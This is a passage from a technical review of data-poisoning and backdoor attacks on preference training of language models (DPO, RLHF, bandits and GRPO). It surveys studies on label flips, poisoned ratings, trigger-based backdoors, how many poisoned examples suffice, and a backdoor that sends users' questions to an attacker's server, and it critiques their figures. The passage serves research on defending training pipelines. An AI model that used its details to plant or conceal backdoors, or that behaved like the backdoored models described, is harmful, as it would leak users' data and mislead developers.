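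Oh's experiments use ten options, an average delay of 100 rounds and a budget of 25 false labels. False labels arrive immediately while honest ones may be delayed, which seems realistic for an attacker with automated accounts. RCDP-UCB had lower regret than RCDB and three other algorithms when all of them could use the same features. As in Di and colleagues' simulations, the designer knew the size of the attack and set the threshold accordingly. Oh warns that a badly calibrated system could treat feedback from legitimate minorities as noise. The weights could cause this because they discount the comparisons about which the learner is most uncertain, which are the ones few people make. For example, honest labels from someone who uses an unusual programming language could count for less than everyone else's.

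### Removing the most influential pairs from DPO

Bandit algorithms choose which responses to compare, but DPO has to work with whatever pairs it receives. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) gives guarantees for a fixed dataset of N pairs in which an attacker has flipped at most K labels. It considers the same linear policies as Yang, Xu and Lai's poisoning attack, so flipping pair i shifts the gradient by an amount of fixed size,

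$$s_i = \beta\,\|\psi(x_i, y_i) - \psi(x_i, y_i')\|,$$

where ψ gives the features of each response and β is the penalty strength. The developer can calculate this number before training, without knowing which label is correct.

The simplest defence, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the largest values of $s_i$ and trains on the rest. It doesn't try to find the flipped pairs. If δ is the largest value that remains, the surviving flips can shift the average gradient by at most

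$$\frac{K\delta}{N - K}.$$

Trimming also discards honest pairs, which introduces a second error, and the guarantee adds the two together. A softer version keeps all the pairs but gives the most influential ones less weight. If training stays within a limited region and the data cover every direction in which the policy can move, the gradient bound limits how far the attacked policy can end up from the one clean data would have produced. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker flips more than K labels, but setting K too high discards more honest pairs.

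The main tests used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit posts, with 384 features from a small text-embedding model. The attacker flipped 30% of the labels. The tests measured how far the resulting policy diverged from the policy trained on clean data, where zero means identical. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest $s_i$, Trim-K reduced this divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version reduced it to 0.064. This is the easiest case for the defence because the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes.

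Trimming helped much less against an attacker who chose flips to promote a particular policy. Ordinary DPO with an extra penalty for moving away from the reference had a divergence of 0.130, and trimming reduced it to 0.118. Most of the flips in such an attack can fall on pairs that Trim-K keeps. With smaller attacks, losing honest data sometimes did more harm than trimming prevented. A developer who sees no sign of manipulation therefore has little reason to trim heavily, but an attacker who makes few flips may be relying on that.

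Trim-K works because flipping a label shifts the gradient by a constant amount, but the shift isn't constant when the policy is a neural network. It still doesn't depend on which response the label favoured, but it changes with the network's weights, so a pair with little influence early in training can have a lot later. The paper includes preliminary experiments with small nonlinear policies but leaves guarantees for them to future work.

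The bandit results have a similar limit. RCDB and RCDP-UCB assume that the reward is linear in the features, and Di and colleagues name neural reward models as an open problem. AA-RUCB treats every response as a separate option. P2R allows nonlinear rewards in principle, but the number of comparisons it needs depends on the eluder dimension, which can be very large for a neural network. A developer could bring a language model closer to RCDB's assumptions by freezing the network and learning only a linear reward from its last hidden state, though d would then be large. Cursor updates all of Composer's weights in every cycle, so the features change as the model learns, and none of these guarantees applies.

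## Attackers who choose the prompts and the responses compared

A regret bound limits the total loss on particular prompts, so its value to a user depends on which prompts it counts. Di and colleagues' bound holds for any sequence of prompts but counts regret only on the prompts that arrive. Bai and colleagues' bound covers an average over prompts, but assumes that they all come from one fixed distribution, and an attacker's prompts do not. Neither bound guarantees that other users are protected from what the model learns from hostile prompts.

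Hostile prompts would matter much less if all the labels were honest. Regret is never negative in any round, so the regret on honest users' prompts could not exceed the total, which Di and colleagues' bound limits. But someone who writes prompts usually rates the answers too, and can write a prompt for which a false answer is acceptable. Suppose the attacker asks for a short story in which a character makes a claim about a bank. A story with a false claim can be as good as one with a true claim, so neither adds any true regret. If the attacker always approves the false version, the model may start repeating the claim to people who ask a plain question about the bank. That loss adds to the total regret only when someone asks such a question. Also, few of the attacker's labels have to count as false, because honest judges who found the two stories equally good would have picked the false version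 half the time.

### Steering a model with prompts and ratings alone

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated attacker only the powers of an ordinary user. The attacker could write prompts and rate the answers, but every answer had to come from the model. Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The training data mixed poisoned examples with ordinary ones from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The standard mix had 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned.

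The main update method was KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which learns from approval or disapproval of single responses and so suits products with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Let f be 1 for approval and −1 for disapproval, and let r be $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. The loss is

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \sigma\big(f\beta(r - z_0)\big)\big],$$

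where $z_0$ measures how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference on that prompt. Training makes approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely. With $z = f\beta(r - z_0)$, the strength of each correction is proportional to σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is 0.25 when z is 0 and only 0.018 when z is 4 or −4. DPO makes its largest corrections where the model most disagrees with a label, whereas KTO makes very small ones there. This could shelter a firmly trained answer from false ratings late in a run. It gives no shelter at the start, when the model is identical to its reference and z is 0 for every response.

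The attack depends on finding prompts that resemble the question the attacker cares about and that make the model give the false answer some of the time. The attacker then approves the false answer and disapproves the ordinary one. A policy with only two possible answers shows why an even balance works best. If the false answer has probability p, the attacker gets the chance to approve it with probability p, and each approval raises its log-odds in proportion to 1 − p. The average push is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001. (Hillel and colleagues attribute the effect to choosing prompts where r is near zero, but r starts at zero on every prompt.)

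Suitable prompts got Zephyr to give the false answer 68% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47% of the time and GPT-5 43% of the time. Hillel and colleagues tested GPT-5 only on whether prompts could produce the false answer, and did not retrain it.

After training, the researchers removed the attacker's framing and asked the model about the subject directly. In one test, the model chose between the ordinary answer and the poisoned one. In another, it answered an open-ended question, and GPT-4o judged whether the response contained the poisoned content.

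| Target behaviour | Training data | Poisoned option chosen | Poisoned open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 2,000 examples, 10% poisoned | 65%, up from 5% | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 2,000 examples, 10% poisoned | 81%, up from 34% | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 10,000 ordinary examples, with one poisoned example per 100 | 73%, up from 34% | Not given |
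| Insecure code | 2,000 examples, 10% poisoned | 53% | 60% |

For the invented animal, the figure was 51% when the attacker's prompts left out the question users would later ask, and 65% when they included it. An attacker who could put false answers directly into the training data, instead of having to get them from the model, reached 97%. The gap between 65% and 97% roughly measures how much an ordinary user's limited access protects the model.

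These attacks would be hard to spot with a general benchmark. On TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge across many subjects, the model scored 63.2% before training and about 60% after the attack with the invented animal.

The multiple-choice results make the attack look stronger than it would be in normal use. People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements, and when Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the false facts, the model mostly went back to its original answers. This held for datasets of up to 5,000 examples, even with 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, 16% of open-ended answers contained the false content, but half of the examples were poisoned, and few attackers could supply that share of a popular product's feedback.

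The insecure code is more worrying. It skips a check that a server is genuine, which leaves the connection open to interception. The 53% on the two-way choice is close to chance, so it shows at most a weak preference for the insecure version. But with only 200 poisoned examples, the model also wrote the insecure version in 60% of open-ended coding answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a behaviour a model already has is easier than overriding facts it has learned. If so, users with ordinary access are most dangerous where a model already varies between several behaviours, some of them unsafe.

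The choice of update method also seems to matter. With DPO on the same data for the invented animal, the figures were about 11% on multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO and conclude that the weakness is not specific to one loss. The results do suggest that DPO is not immune, but 11% is far below KTO's 65%. The loss formulas don't explain the difference, since DPO's first correction on a poisoned pair is, if anything, larger. Training settings such as the learning rate may explain it, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the loss.

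### Why more honest feedback may not dilute an attack

Hillel and colleagues separately varied the numbers of poisoned and ordinary examples about financial news, and found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Millions of honest ratings may therefore not cancel out a few hundred false ones. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model the same way, while most ordinary examples push it in unrelated directions and so do little to counter the attack. They also cite Souly and others, who similarly found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data.

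Rough arithmetic makes this explanation plausible. Suppose each example is a push of length 1 on the model's weights. A hundred poisoned examples pushing the same way add up to 100. If 10,000 ordinary examples push in random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, they typically add up to only about 1.6 along the attacker's direction. But if each ordinary example opposed the attack with just 1% of its push, the 10,000 together would cancel it. Honest ratings that reward a model for admitting ignorance might oppose false claims about any invented animal, so the effect of ordinary feedback could vary a lot between subjects.

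The attacker's share of all feedback is therefore a poor measure of the risk to a particular topic. Suppose that, in the earlier case of a thousand false labels about one obscure library, one honest rating in 100,000 concerns that library.

| Honest ratings in total | Attacker's share of all ratings | Honest ratings on the topic | Attacker's share on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 10 | 99% |
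| 10 million | 0.01% | 100 | 91% |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 billion | 0.0001% | 10,000 | 9% |

If 73% of honest users prefer the safe response, the attacker keeps the majority on this topic until honest users have supplied about 2,200 ratings on it, or 220 million across all topics. If the topic is new, or only the attacker has a reason to ask about it, it gets no honest ratings however many the product collects, and the attacker supplies 100% of the ratings on it.

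The guarantee in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* shows the same problem from the defender's side. It bounds how far the trained weights can move by dividing the gradient bound by a number that depends on how well the pairs cover the least-covered direction in the features. The gradient bound shrinks with the global share of false labels. But if a topic has its own feature and makes up one pair in 100,000, the divisor is so small that the bound on the weights is at least 100,000 times the gradient bound, for β of 1 or less. Even a tiny global share of false labels can therefore make the guarantee too loose to be useful for that topic.

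### Writing whole preference pairs

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied attackers who add whole pairs to public datasets, which many developers were then using for training. Their simulated attacker wanted a model to mention a chosen brand or group favourably or unfavourably. The researchers used another language model to rewrite good replies to include such mentions, and added pairs in which the rewritten replies won. These pairs amounted to about 1% of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and 4.6% of HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons between assistants' replies.

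A reward model trained on the poisoned HH-RLHF data scored the attacker's replies above the ones people had originally favoured in 95% of comparisons for favourable mentions and 80% for unfavourable ones, compared with 31% and 14% for a clean reward model. The attacker had only added pairs in which the rewritten replies beat replies that people had rejected, but the reward model also learned to rank them above replies that people had favoured. The poisoned model's accuracy on honest pairs stayed at 71.8%, so a developer who checked only that score would not have detected the attack.

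Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained a language model against the reward model. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and trained the language model on the ones the reward model scored highest. They repeated this three times. In 18 of 24 combinations of brand or group, sentiment and dataset, the mentions the attacker wanted became more common and appeared for at least 10% of test prompts. On HH-RLHF, favourable mentions appeared in at least 95% of the top-ranked replies for each of the six targets. A company would soon notice an assistant that praised one brand in almost every answer, so this is better evidence of how quickly training can amplify a false preference than of a practical advertising scheme.

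The amplification comes from sampling many replies and keeping one. If 1% of replies contain the mention the attacker wants, a batch of 32 has a 28% chance of including at least one. If 5% do, the chance is 81%. A reward model that always preferred such replies would therefore raise their share from 1% to 28% in the next round's training data. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that the attack succeeded in every case where the language model produced the mention more than 5.3% of the time before these rounds began. The attacker had raised that rate by also poisoning the language model's initial training. When a clean reward model chose among the poisoned model's replies, it picked few that contained the mention until they formed a majority. Keeping the two models' training data separate would therefore make the attack harder.

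How many pairs such an attacker needs is the subject of Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. Their attacker adds pairs to an existing dataset until training produces a policy close to the target. They first consider two-step RLHF with a linear reward. At the weights the attacker wants, the honest pairs pull the reward model away, and the added pairs have to pull it back. If a poisoned pair has a reward gap of x according to the target weights, its pull is

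$$\frac{x}{1 + e^{x}}.$$

A pair with a tiny gap contains little information about the target, and one with a huge gap also contributes little because a reward model with the target weights would predict its label almost perfectly. The pull is greatest, at 0.278, when the gap is about 1.28. At that gap the Bradley-Terry model gives the favoured response a 78% chance of winning, so the most efficient poisoned pairs need not be blatant.

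The number of pairs required is then the total opposing pull of the honest data, divided by 0.278. Suppose one feature describes the topic, and there are 100 honest comparisons on it in which the safe response leads by 1. If the attacker wants the unsafe response to lead by 1 instead, the honest pairs oppose this with a total pull of about 46, so the attacker needs about 166 pairs. Honest pairs on other topics don't add to the cost as long as the target agrees with honest users there, because their labels already match what the target weights predict. The answer is 166 whether the whole dataset contains a thousand pairs or a billion. (Nika and colleagues line the poisoned pairs up with the target weights, which works exactly only when the honest pull points the same way. Pairs lined up with the honest pull would avoid this restriction, and the formula for their number is the same.)

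Nika and colleagues give an upper limit on the number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs. When they replace honest users' actual opposition to the target with a worst-case limit, this number grows in proportion to the dataset. That many pairs are enough, but fewer might also work, and the attacker needs none if honest users already agree with the target. Yang and colleagues, in their analysis of label flips in DPO, take the result to mean that the attacker needs that many, which it does not show.

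Nika and colleagues also compare two-step RLHF with DPO and conclude that DPO holds more tightly to the reference policy as the target moves further from it. This rests on a lower bound for DPO of roughly

$$\frac{\lambda}{0.278}\,\|\theta^{\dagger} - \theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2 - \bar n$$

poisoned pairs, where $\theta^{\dagger}$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the weights of the target and reference policies, $\bar n$ is the number of existing pairs, and λ is the strength of an added penalty on the distance between the model's weights and the reference's. For an empty dataset, a distance of 10 and λ = 1, this gives about 360 pairs. With 100,000 existing pairs, the bound stays below zero until the distance exceeds 167. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that it is useful only for small datasets or distant targets. The standard DPO loss also lacks the added penalty, and without it the bound disappears.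 The theorem is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary DPO system resists poisoning better than a system with a separate reward model.

An attacker in this theory also knows the whole dataset and can write a pair of responses with almost any difference in features. Someone adding files to a public dataset might come close to that, but a chatbot user can only compare the responses it gives.

### Choosing which labels to flip

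An attacker who flips labels needs access to existing pairs, for example through paid annotators, but doesn't have to write anything. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, looked for the most effective labels to flip to promote or demote target responses. One of their methods estimates how each flip would change the trained reward model. The other flips labels on the pairs that most resemble the target. This simpler method was often competitive, and sometimes much better.

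In a safety test with LLaMA-7B, attacks that flipped 0.3% of the labels succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and defences designed for other kinds of poisoning made almost no difference. In simulated control and product recommendation, attacks often needed to flip between 1% and 10% of the labels. Flipping the nearest pairs worked well, which suggests that the share of relevant labels flipped matters here too. If 1% of a dataset is relevant to the target, flipping 0.3% of all labels can flip 30% of the relevant ones.

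Yang and colleagues' attacker needs flips whose gradient shifts add up to a required total, so the directions of those shifts matter a great deal. If each shift has length 1, 100 flips can move the gradient by 100 when the shifts all point in the same direction, but by only 10 when they are at right angles to one another. If no two shifts have a cosine above 0.2, 100 flips can move the gradient by at most about 46. Yang and colleagues use this kind of calculation to certify that some attacks are impossible within a given number of flips, whatever method the attacker uses.

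They also propose two ways to find the flips. One searches for the smallest set by recasting the task as a problem about points on a lattice, but it is too slow for large collections. The other flips the pair whose shift best matches the change still needed, subtracts that shift from the change, and repeats. This second method is guaranteed to find the right flips only if the shifts overlap very little. For ten flips of equal strength, the largest cosine between any two shifts must be below about 0.05. A dataset with many similar questions would fail this condition, although in simulations the method often worked even when the overlap was far above the limit.

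On 50 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, both methods recovered the same seven flips. Policies trained with the recovered flips were about 0.012 from the target by the paper's measure, while the attacked policy was about 0.224 from the one trained on clean labels. But Yang and colleagues had chosen the flips first and defined the target as the policy that resulted. The test therefore shows that an attacker can recover a solution known to exist, but not that seven flips could install a harmful policy chosen in advance.

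Sparse coverage of a topic therefore helps attackers who add new pairs and hinders those who flip existing labels. If a dataset contains no comparisons about a library, nobody can flip labels to promote an unsafe way of using it, but there are also no honest comparisons to counteract new pairs that promote it. A developer who collects more honest comparisons on neglected topics reduces the effect of added pairs but creates more labels to flip, so it would make sense to control who can edit the labels at the same time.

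### From fixed datasets to a preference stream

All these results come from fixed datasets. Hillel and colleagues studied the attacker most like a user of a deployed product, but even they trained on prepared examples and didn't collect more feedback from the changed model. Their data also included both the approved false answer and the disapproved ordinary answer for each attack prompt, whereas a real user often sees and rates only one.

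Some of the mathematics still applies online, including the fixed gradient shift from each flip in Yang and colleagues' setting. But new honest pairs keep changing the total that the attacker has to match, so flips that were once enough may stop being enough. In the example with one feature, the attacker would have to add about 166 poisoned pairs for every 100 new honest comparisons on the topic, for as long as honest users kept making them. Wu and colleagues' theory, which explains why an attack tuned on known pairs also works on new ones, applies less well to a stream. It assumes that old and new pairs come from the same distribution, but each update to an online system changes which responses people see.

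That change can help the attacker. If one answer in a thousand shows the target behaviour, a user who can only rate answers can approve it about once per thousand attempts. If an update raises the rate to one in ten, the user gets about 100 chances in the same number of attempts. Best-of-Venom shows how quickly repeated sampling and selection can raise such a rate, even though its preference data never changed. In a live system, a more common target behaviour would also appear in more of the comparisons collected for the next update.

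Honest users could reverse the trend, because they would see the target behaviour more often too and could disapprove of it. This would probably work against an assistant that praised one brand in every reply, but it would be a poor defence against the insecure code in Hillel and colleagues' experiment. That code runs normally, so an honest programmer who doesn't notice the missing check may keep it, and a system like Cursor's would then treat that as approval.

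## Unsafe behaviour on rare inputs that average regret barely counts

A programmer who receives that insecure code has a chance to notice the missing check. An attacker can prevent this by teaching the model to misbehave only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase that ordinary users almost never type. Researchers call this a backdoor. The model behaves normally on all other prompts, so feedback from honest users contains no evidence of the problem.

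Such a rare failure barely affects regret. Suppose the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 rounds, the model fails every time, and each failure adds 1 to the true regret. Over a million rounds, these failures add 10. Ignoring constants, a bound of order √T, where T is the number of rounds, allows a total of about 1,000, so the model can meet its bound and still fail every time the trigger appears.

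| Rounds | Regret from the trigger | Bound of √T | Bound of d√T with 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |

The loss from the trigger grows in proportion to T, so a model that kept failing would eventually exceed the bound. With 100 features, this would take about 100 trillion rounds and require honest labels on the triggered prompts. If only the attacker knows the trigger, the attacker supplies all of those labels. The attacker can also leave the trigger unused until needed, and the backdoor adds nothing to regret until then.

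### Installing a backdoor with false preferences

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, showed that false preferences can install a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests on many topics when the prompt contains a trigger. The attacker adds the trigger to some prompts and swaps the labels on their responses, so the reward model learns to favour harmful answers when the trigger is present, and the language model then learns to give them. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for the reinforcement learning step, the attacker had to poison about 4% of the preference pairs.

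DPO can be poisoned with much less data. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, first trained a model on clean data and ranked the pairs by how strongly it agreed with their labels. They then added the trigger to the top pairs and flipped their labels. These flips have an unusually large effect on DPO because they contradict the model most. When 0.5% of the pairs were poisoned this way and Llama 2 7B was trained for five passes through the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of its answers to prompts with the trigger at 3.42 out of 5. Poisoning 4% of the pairs at random gave 3.43.

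In that dataset, 0.5% is about 212 pairs. RCDB, the bandit algorithm that gives uncertain comparisons less weight, can tolerate 1,000 false labels in a million without losing its square-root rate. If 212 pairs were still enough in a larger dataset, an attacker could stay well within a tolerance of that size.

Choosing the pairs requires a model similar to the one under attack. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B, so an attacker who ranked them using the wrong model could lose much of the advantage. The trigger also makes the attack easier. Without one, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25% of the labels to get the effect of flipping 50% at random. The trigger probably helps because honest pairs counteract a general change in behaviour but don't contain the trigger.

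Models vary widely in how susceptible they are to poisoning. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models with two attacks. One poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF to make the model mention a chosen company, politician or political issue, and the other poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback to make its answers worse in a chosen respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. Averaged over four targets, the first attack raised the share of answers that contained the mention when the trigger was present by 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others. The increase also depended on the target. For Llama 3 8B, it was 6 points for Tesla and 86 for Trump. Without the trigger, most models' behaviour differed from that of a clean model by less than 2%.

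The choice of training method made less difference. Fu and colleagues repeated the second attack on Llama 2 7B with five preference-learning methods. Scores dropped by an average of 30 points with DPO and 23 with IPO, the most resistant method. A version of DPO designed for noisy labels hardly helped, with a drop of 29 points. Such methods are typically built for randomly scattered mistakes, but a backdoor attack puts all its false labels on prompts with the same unusual feature.

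Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share, r, and measured the share of triggered answers that mentioned the target, f. They describe the relationship as log-linear. For Tesla and Qwen-1.5-14B, their fitted equation is

$$\log f = 153.99\,r - 7.36.$$

They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour, but the equation implies nearly the opposite. The frequency f starts at 0.06%. Raising the poison share r by one percentage point multiplies f by about 4.7, but raising r by a tenth of a point multiplies f by only 1.17. The equation also fits poorly at larger doses. At r = 3% it gives a frequency of about 6%, while the main experiment measured about 65%, and at r = 5% it gives 140%, which is impossible. The experiments show that a few per cent of poison can dramatically change a susceptible model's behaviour, but they do not establish that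 a tiny share can.

A trigger that is rare during training may become common later. In another of Fu and colleagues' experiments, every prompt stated the current year. The researchers used 2022 and 2023 for clean pairs and 2024 and 2025 for poisoned ones, then tested the models on years that had not appeared in training. Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, but 63 for 2020 and 2021. The model had learned a rule that extended to later years, not just the two poisoned years in its training data. An attacker could use a rule like this to install behaviour that almost no prompts trigger today but all prompts trigger after a certain date.

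A model that learns a false preference does not always act on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment that used *PoisonBench*'s training procedure with 10% of the pairs poisoned. DPO raised the share of poisoned training pairs on which the model preferred the attacker's response from 6.5% to 98.7% for a Pythia model and from 1.3% to 99.6% for a Qwen model. Yet on new prompts the models produced the target behaviour much less often. The paper suggests this is because DPO trains the model to rank one response above another, which is possible while both remain unlikely. If the attacker's response starts with a probability of one in a billion and its rival with one in a million, DPO can reverse their order without users ever seeing either.

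### Whether the attacker needs a fixed number or a fixed share

A product with 100 million preference pairs would be hard to attack if the attacker had to poison 0.5% of them, or 500,000 pairs, but easy if 212 were always enough. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor that made the model write gibberish, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

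They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where a model learns to imitate example answers. Increasing the clean data for Llama 3.1 8B from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed to make it comply with harmful requests.

Souly and colleagues did not test preference data, and they note that earlier studies of poisoned preferences had not varied the mixture of clean and poisoned examples. No published experiment appears to have done this since for triggered preference pairs in a way that separates the effect of the number of poisoned pairs from the effect of their share. Fu and colleagues varied the share in a dataset of fixed size, so the number changed too. The closest evidence comes from Hillel and colleagues, who found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most in their attack through ratings, which used no trigger.

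There is a theoretical reason to expect the same for triggers. In Nika and colleagues' analysis, honest pairs make an attack more expensive only if they pull against the weights that the attacker wants. If the trigger has a feature of its own, no honest pair pulls on its weight, and the only resistance comes from the penalty on large weights. Suppose the safe response leads by 2 on ordinary prompts and the attacker wants the unsafe one to lead by 2 when the trigger is present. The trigger then has to shift the gap by 4. If the penalty strength is 1, the trigger feature differs by 1 in each poisoned pair, and plentiful honest data fixes the other weights, this takes about

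$$\frac{4}{\sigma(-2)} \approx 34$$

poisoned pairs, however many honest pairs there are.

This depends on whether the training loss is summed or averaged over pairs. Nika and colleagues' formula sums it. If a developer instead averages the loss and keeps the same penalty, each additional honest pair reduces the weight of the poisoned pairs relative to the penalty, so the attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the pairs. Neural networks also don't give each trigger a separate feature, so only an experiment can settle the question.

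Even when an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, the number needed varies between attacks. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs meant to install a backdoor in how Qwen3-4B uses software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The choice of examples can matter just as much. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), which fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, attack success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples were poisoned, with the number of poisoned examples, the trigger and the target behaviour held constant.

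The *SilentCall* experiments also found that clean data helps hide the backdoor. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model tended to misbehave even without the trigger, which made the attack easy to detect. In a live product, honest users would supply the clean examples and so help train the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent.

### Combining small amounts of poison at two stages

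Developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers before training it on preferences. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, examined attacks that poison both stages. They used Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuning data had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. To poison a refusal, they added a trigger to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. To poison a preference pair, they added the same trigger and swapped the labels.

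Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, raised the attack success rate above 90% immediately after fine-tuning. Clean preference training with either DPO or PPO then reduced the rate to nearly zero in all four models. A developer who tested the finished model, even with the right trigger, would have concluded that preference training had removed the backdoor.

The results changed when some of the preference pairs were also false. The table gives results for Qwen3 1.7B with DPO. The numbers of poisoned examples are estimates that assume the researchers used all of the roughly 42,500 pairs Pathmanathan and colleagues counted in the same dataset.

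| Refusals poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Poisoned examples in total | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | Up to 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 640 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 850 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 300 | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 450 | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues add the two percentages to get a total budget. By that measure, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs uses the same budget as poisoning 1.5% of the pairs, and works better. But 1% of the refusals is 45 examples, while 1% of the pairs is about 425, so the sum has little meaning. Counting examples strengthens their conclusion, since splitting the poison succeeded more often with about 30% fewer examples. It also weakens another of their comparisons, which treats poisoning 2% of the refusals and 0.5% of the pairs as a larger attack that did worse, even though it used fewer examples.

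PPO was harder to poison. Swapping the labels on 5% of the reward model's pairs had almost no effect alone, and poisoning 2% of the refusals had almost none when the preference data was clean. Doing both produced high attack success rates in the three larger models, but not in Qwen3 1.7B. This is good evidence that clean preference training had suppressed the original backdoor without erasing it, because the poisoned preferences could not have created the behaviour alone. The DPO results are less clear, since false preferences alone could install a backdoor there.

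The two stages reinforce each other only if they use the same trigger. In a test with Llama 3 8B, the researchers used one trigger for 1% of the refusals and a different one for 1% of the DPO pairs. A clean reward model scored answers to harmful requests 1.14 on average without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning trigger and −5.23 with the preference trigger. Attackers who don't know about each other would therefore gain little from each other's work. A single attacker who can reach both datasets poses a greater danger, as do several who agree on a trigger.

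A clean stage between two poisoned ones also helped the defender. When the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a poisoned reward model, the backdoor did not return. However, a backdoor installed during DPO persisted through poisoned PPO. Clean updates might also help a model that learns continuously, but the study used a fixed sequence of stages and did not test this.

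Clean preference training does not reliably suppress a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests a 4-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data was 0.1% poisoned. An attack counted as successful if at least one of 32 attempts showed the target behaviour. The success rate was 0.2% after pretraining, 22.5% after fine-tuning and 24.2% after DPO. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), DPO on 10,000 examples of mathematical reasoning reduced the success rate of an attack planted earlier, but left it above 50%.

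The difference may come from how closely the clean data matches the poisoned behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues' preference data came from a collection about harmful requests, so clean training repeatedly rewarded the model for behaving well on the kind of prompt the attacker had poisoned. Maths problems would give a model much less practice at resisting an unrelated backdoor. If this explanation is right, a developer can't expect honest feedback on everyday tasks to remove a backdoor that affects another task.

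### When clean training makes a backdoor stronger

Later training can also amplify a backdoor if the target behaviour earns a high reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on data that included examples of sending the user's question to a server run by the attacker, which returned correct answers. After fine-tuning, the models contacted the server in at most 0.2% of cases, so an ordinary test would probably have missed the behaviour.

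The researchers then used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times and training favours answers that score above their average. The questions and rewards were clean, but answers that used the server were more often correct, so training made the model use it more. For the first 144 steps, Qwen3-8B never contacted the server on training questions. By step 300 it did so on nearly all of them, and by step 600 on about 20% of questions from other datasets too. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 98% on training questions and 13% on questions from other datasets.

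A version with a trigger was more selective. Qwen3-8B came to contact the server on about 30% of new questions that contained the trigger and on none of the others. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were about 73% and 7%.

Contacting the server is the better choice under the reward used in training, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy on new questions rose from about 10% to 30%. A learner with low regret should therefore adopt the behaviour. The attacker sees every question the model forwards, but the reward does not count this harm. Lai and colleagues rewarded correct answers rather than users' approval, but a preference stream could have the same effect. Programmers would keep code they liked without knowing that the model had sent their request to an attacker.

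The attacker can also use the server to influence what the model says when it isn't using the server. In one test, the server's responses told Qwen3-8B to copy a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer into its answers. Training rewarded these answers because they were correct. On separate questions about which printer to buy, mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68%, even when the model did not contact the server. In a similar test, the frequency of insecure code rose from 6% to 72%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the recommendation, so safety training can block this route when the instruction looks suspicious, but it did not stop the model from forwarding questions.

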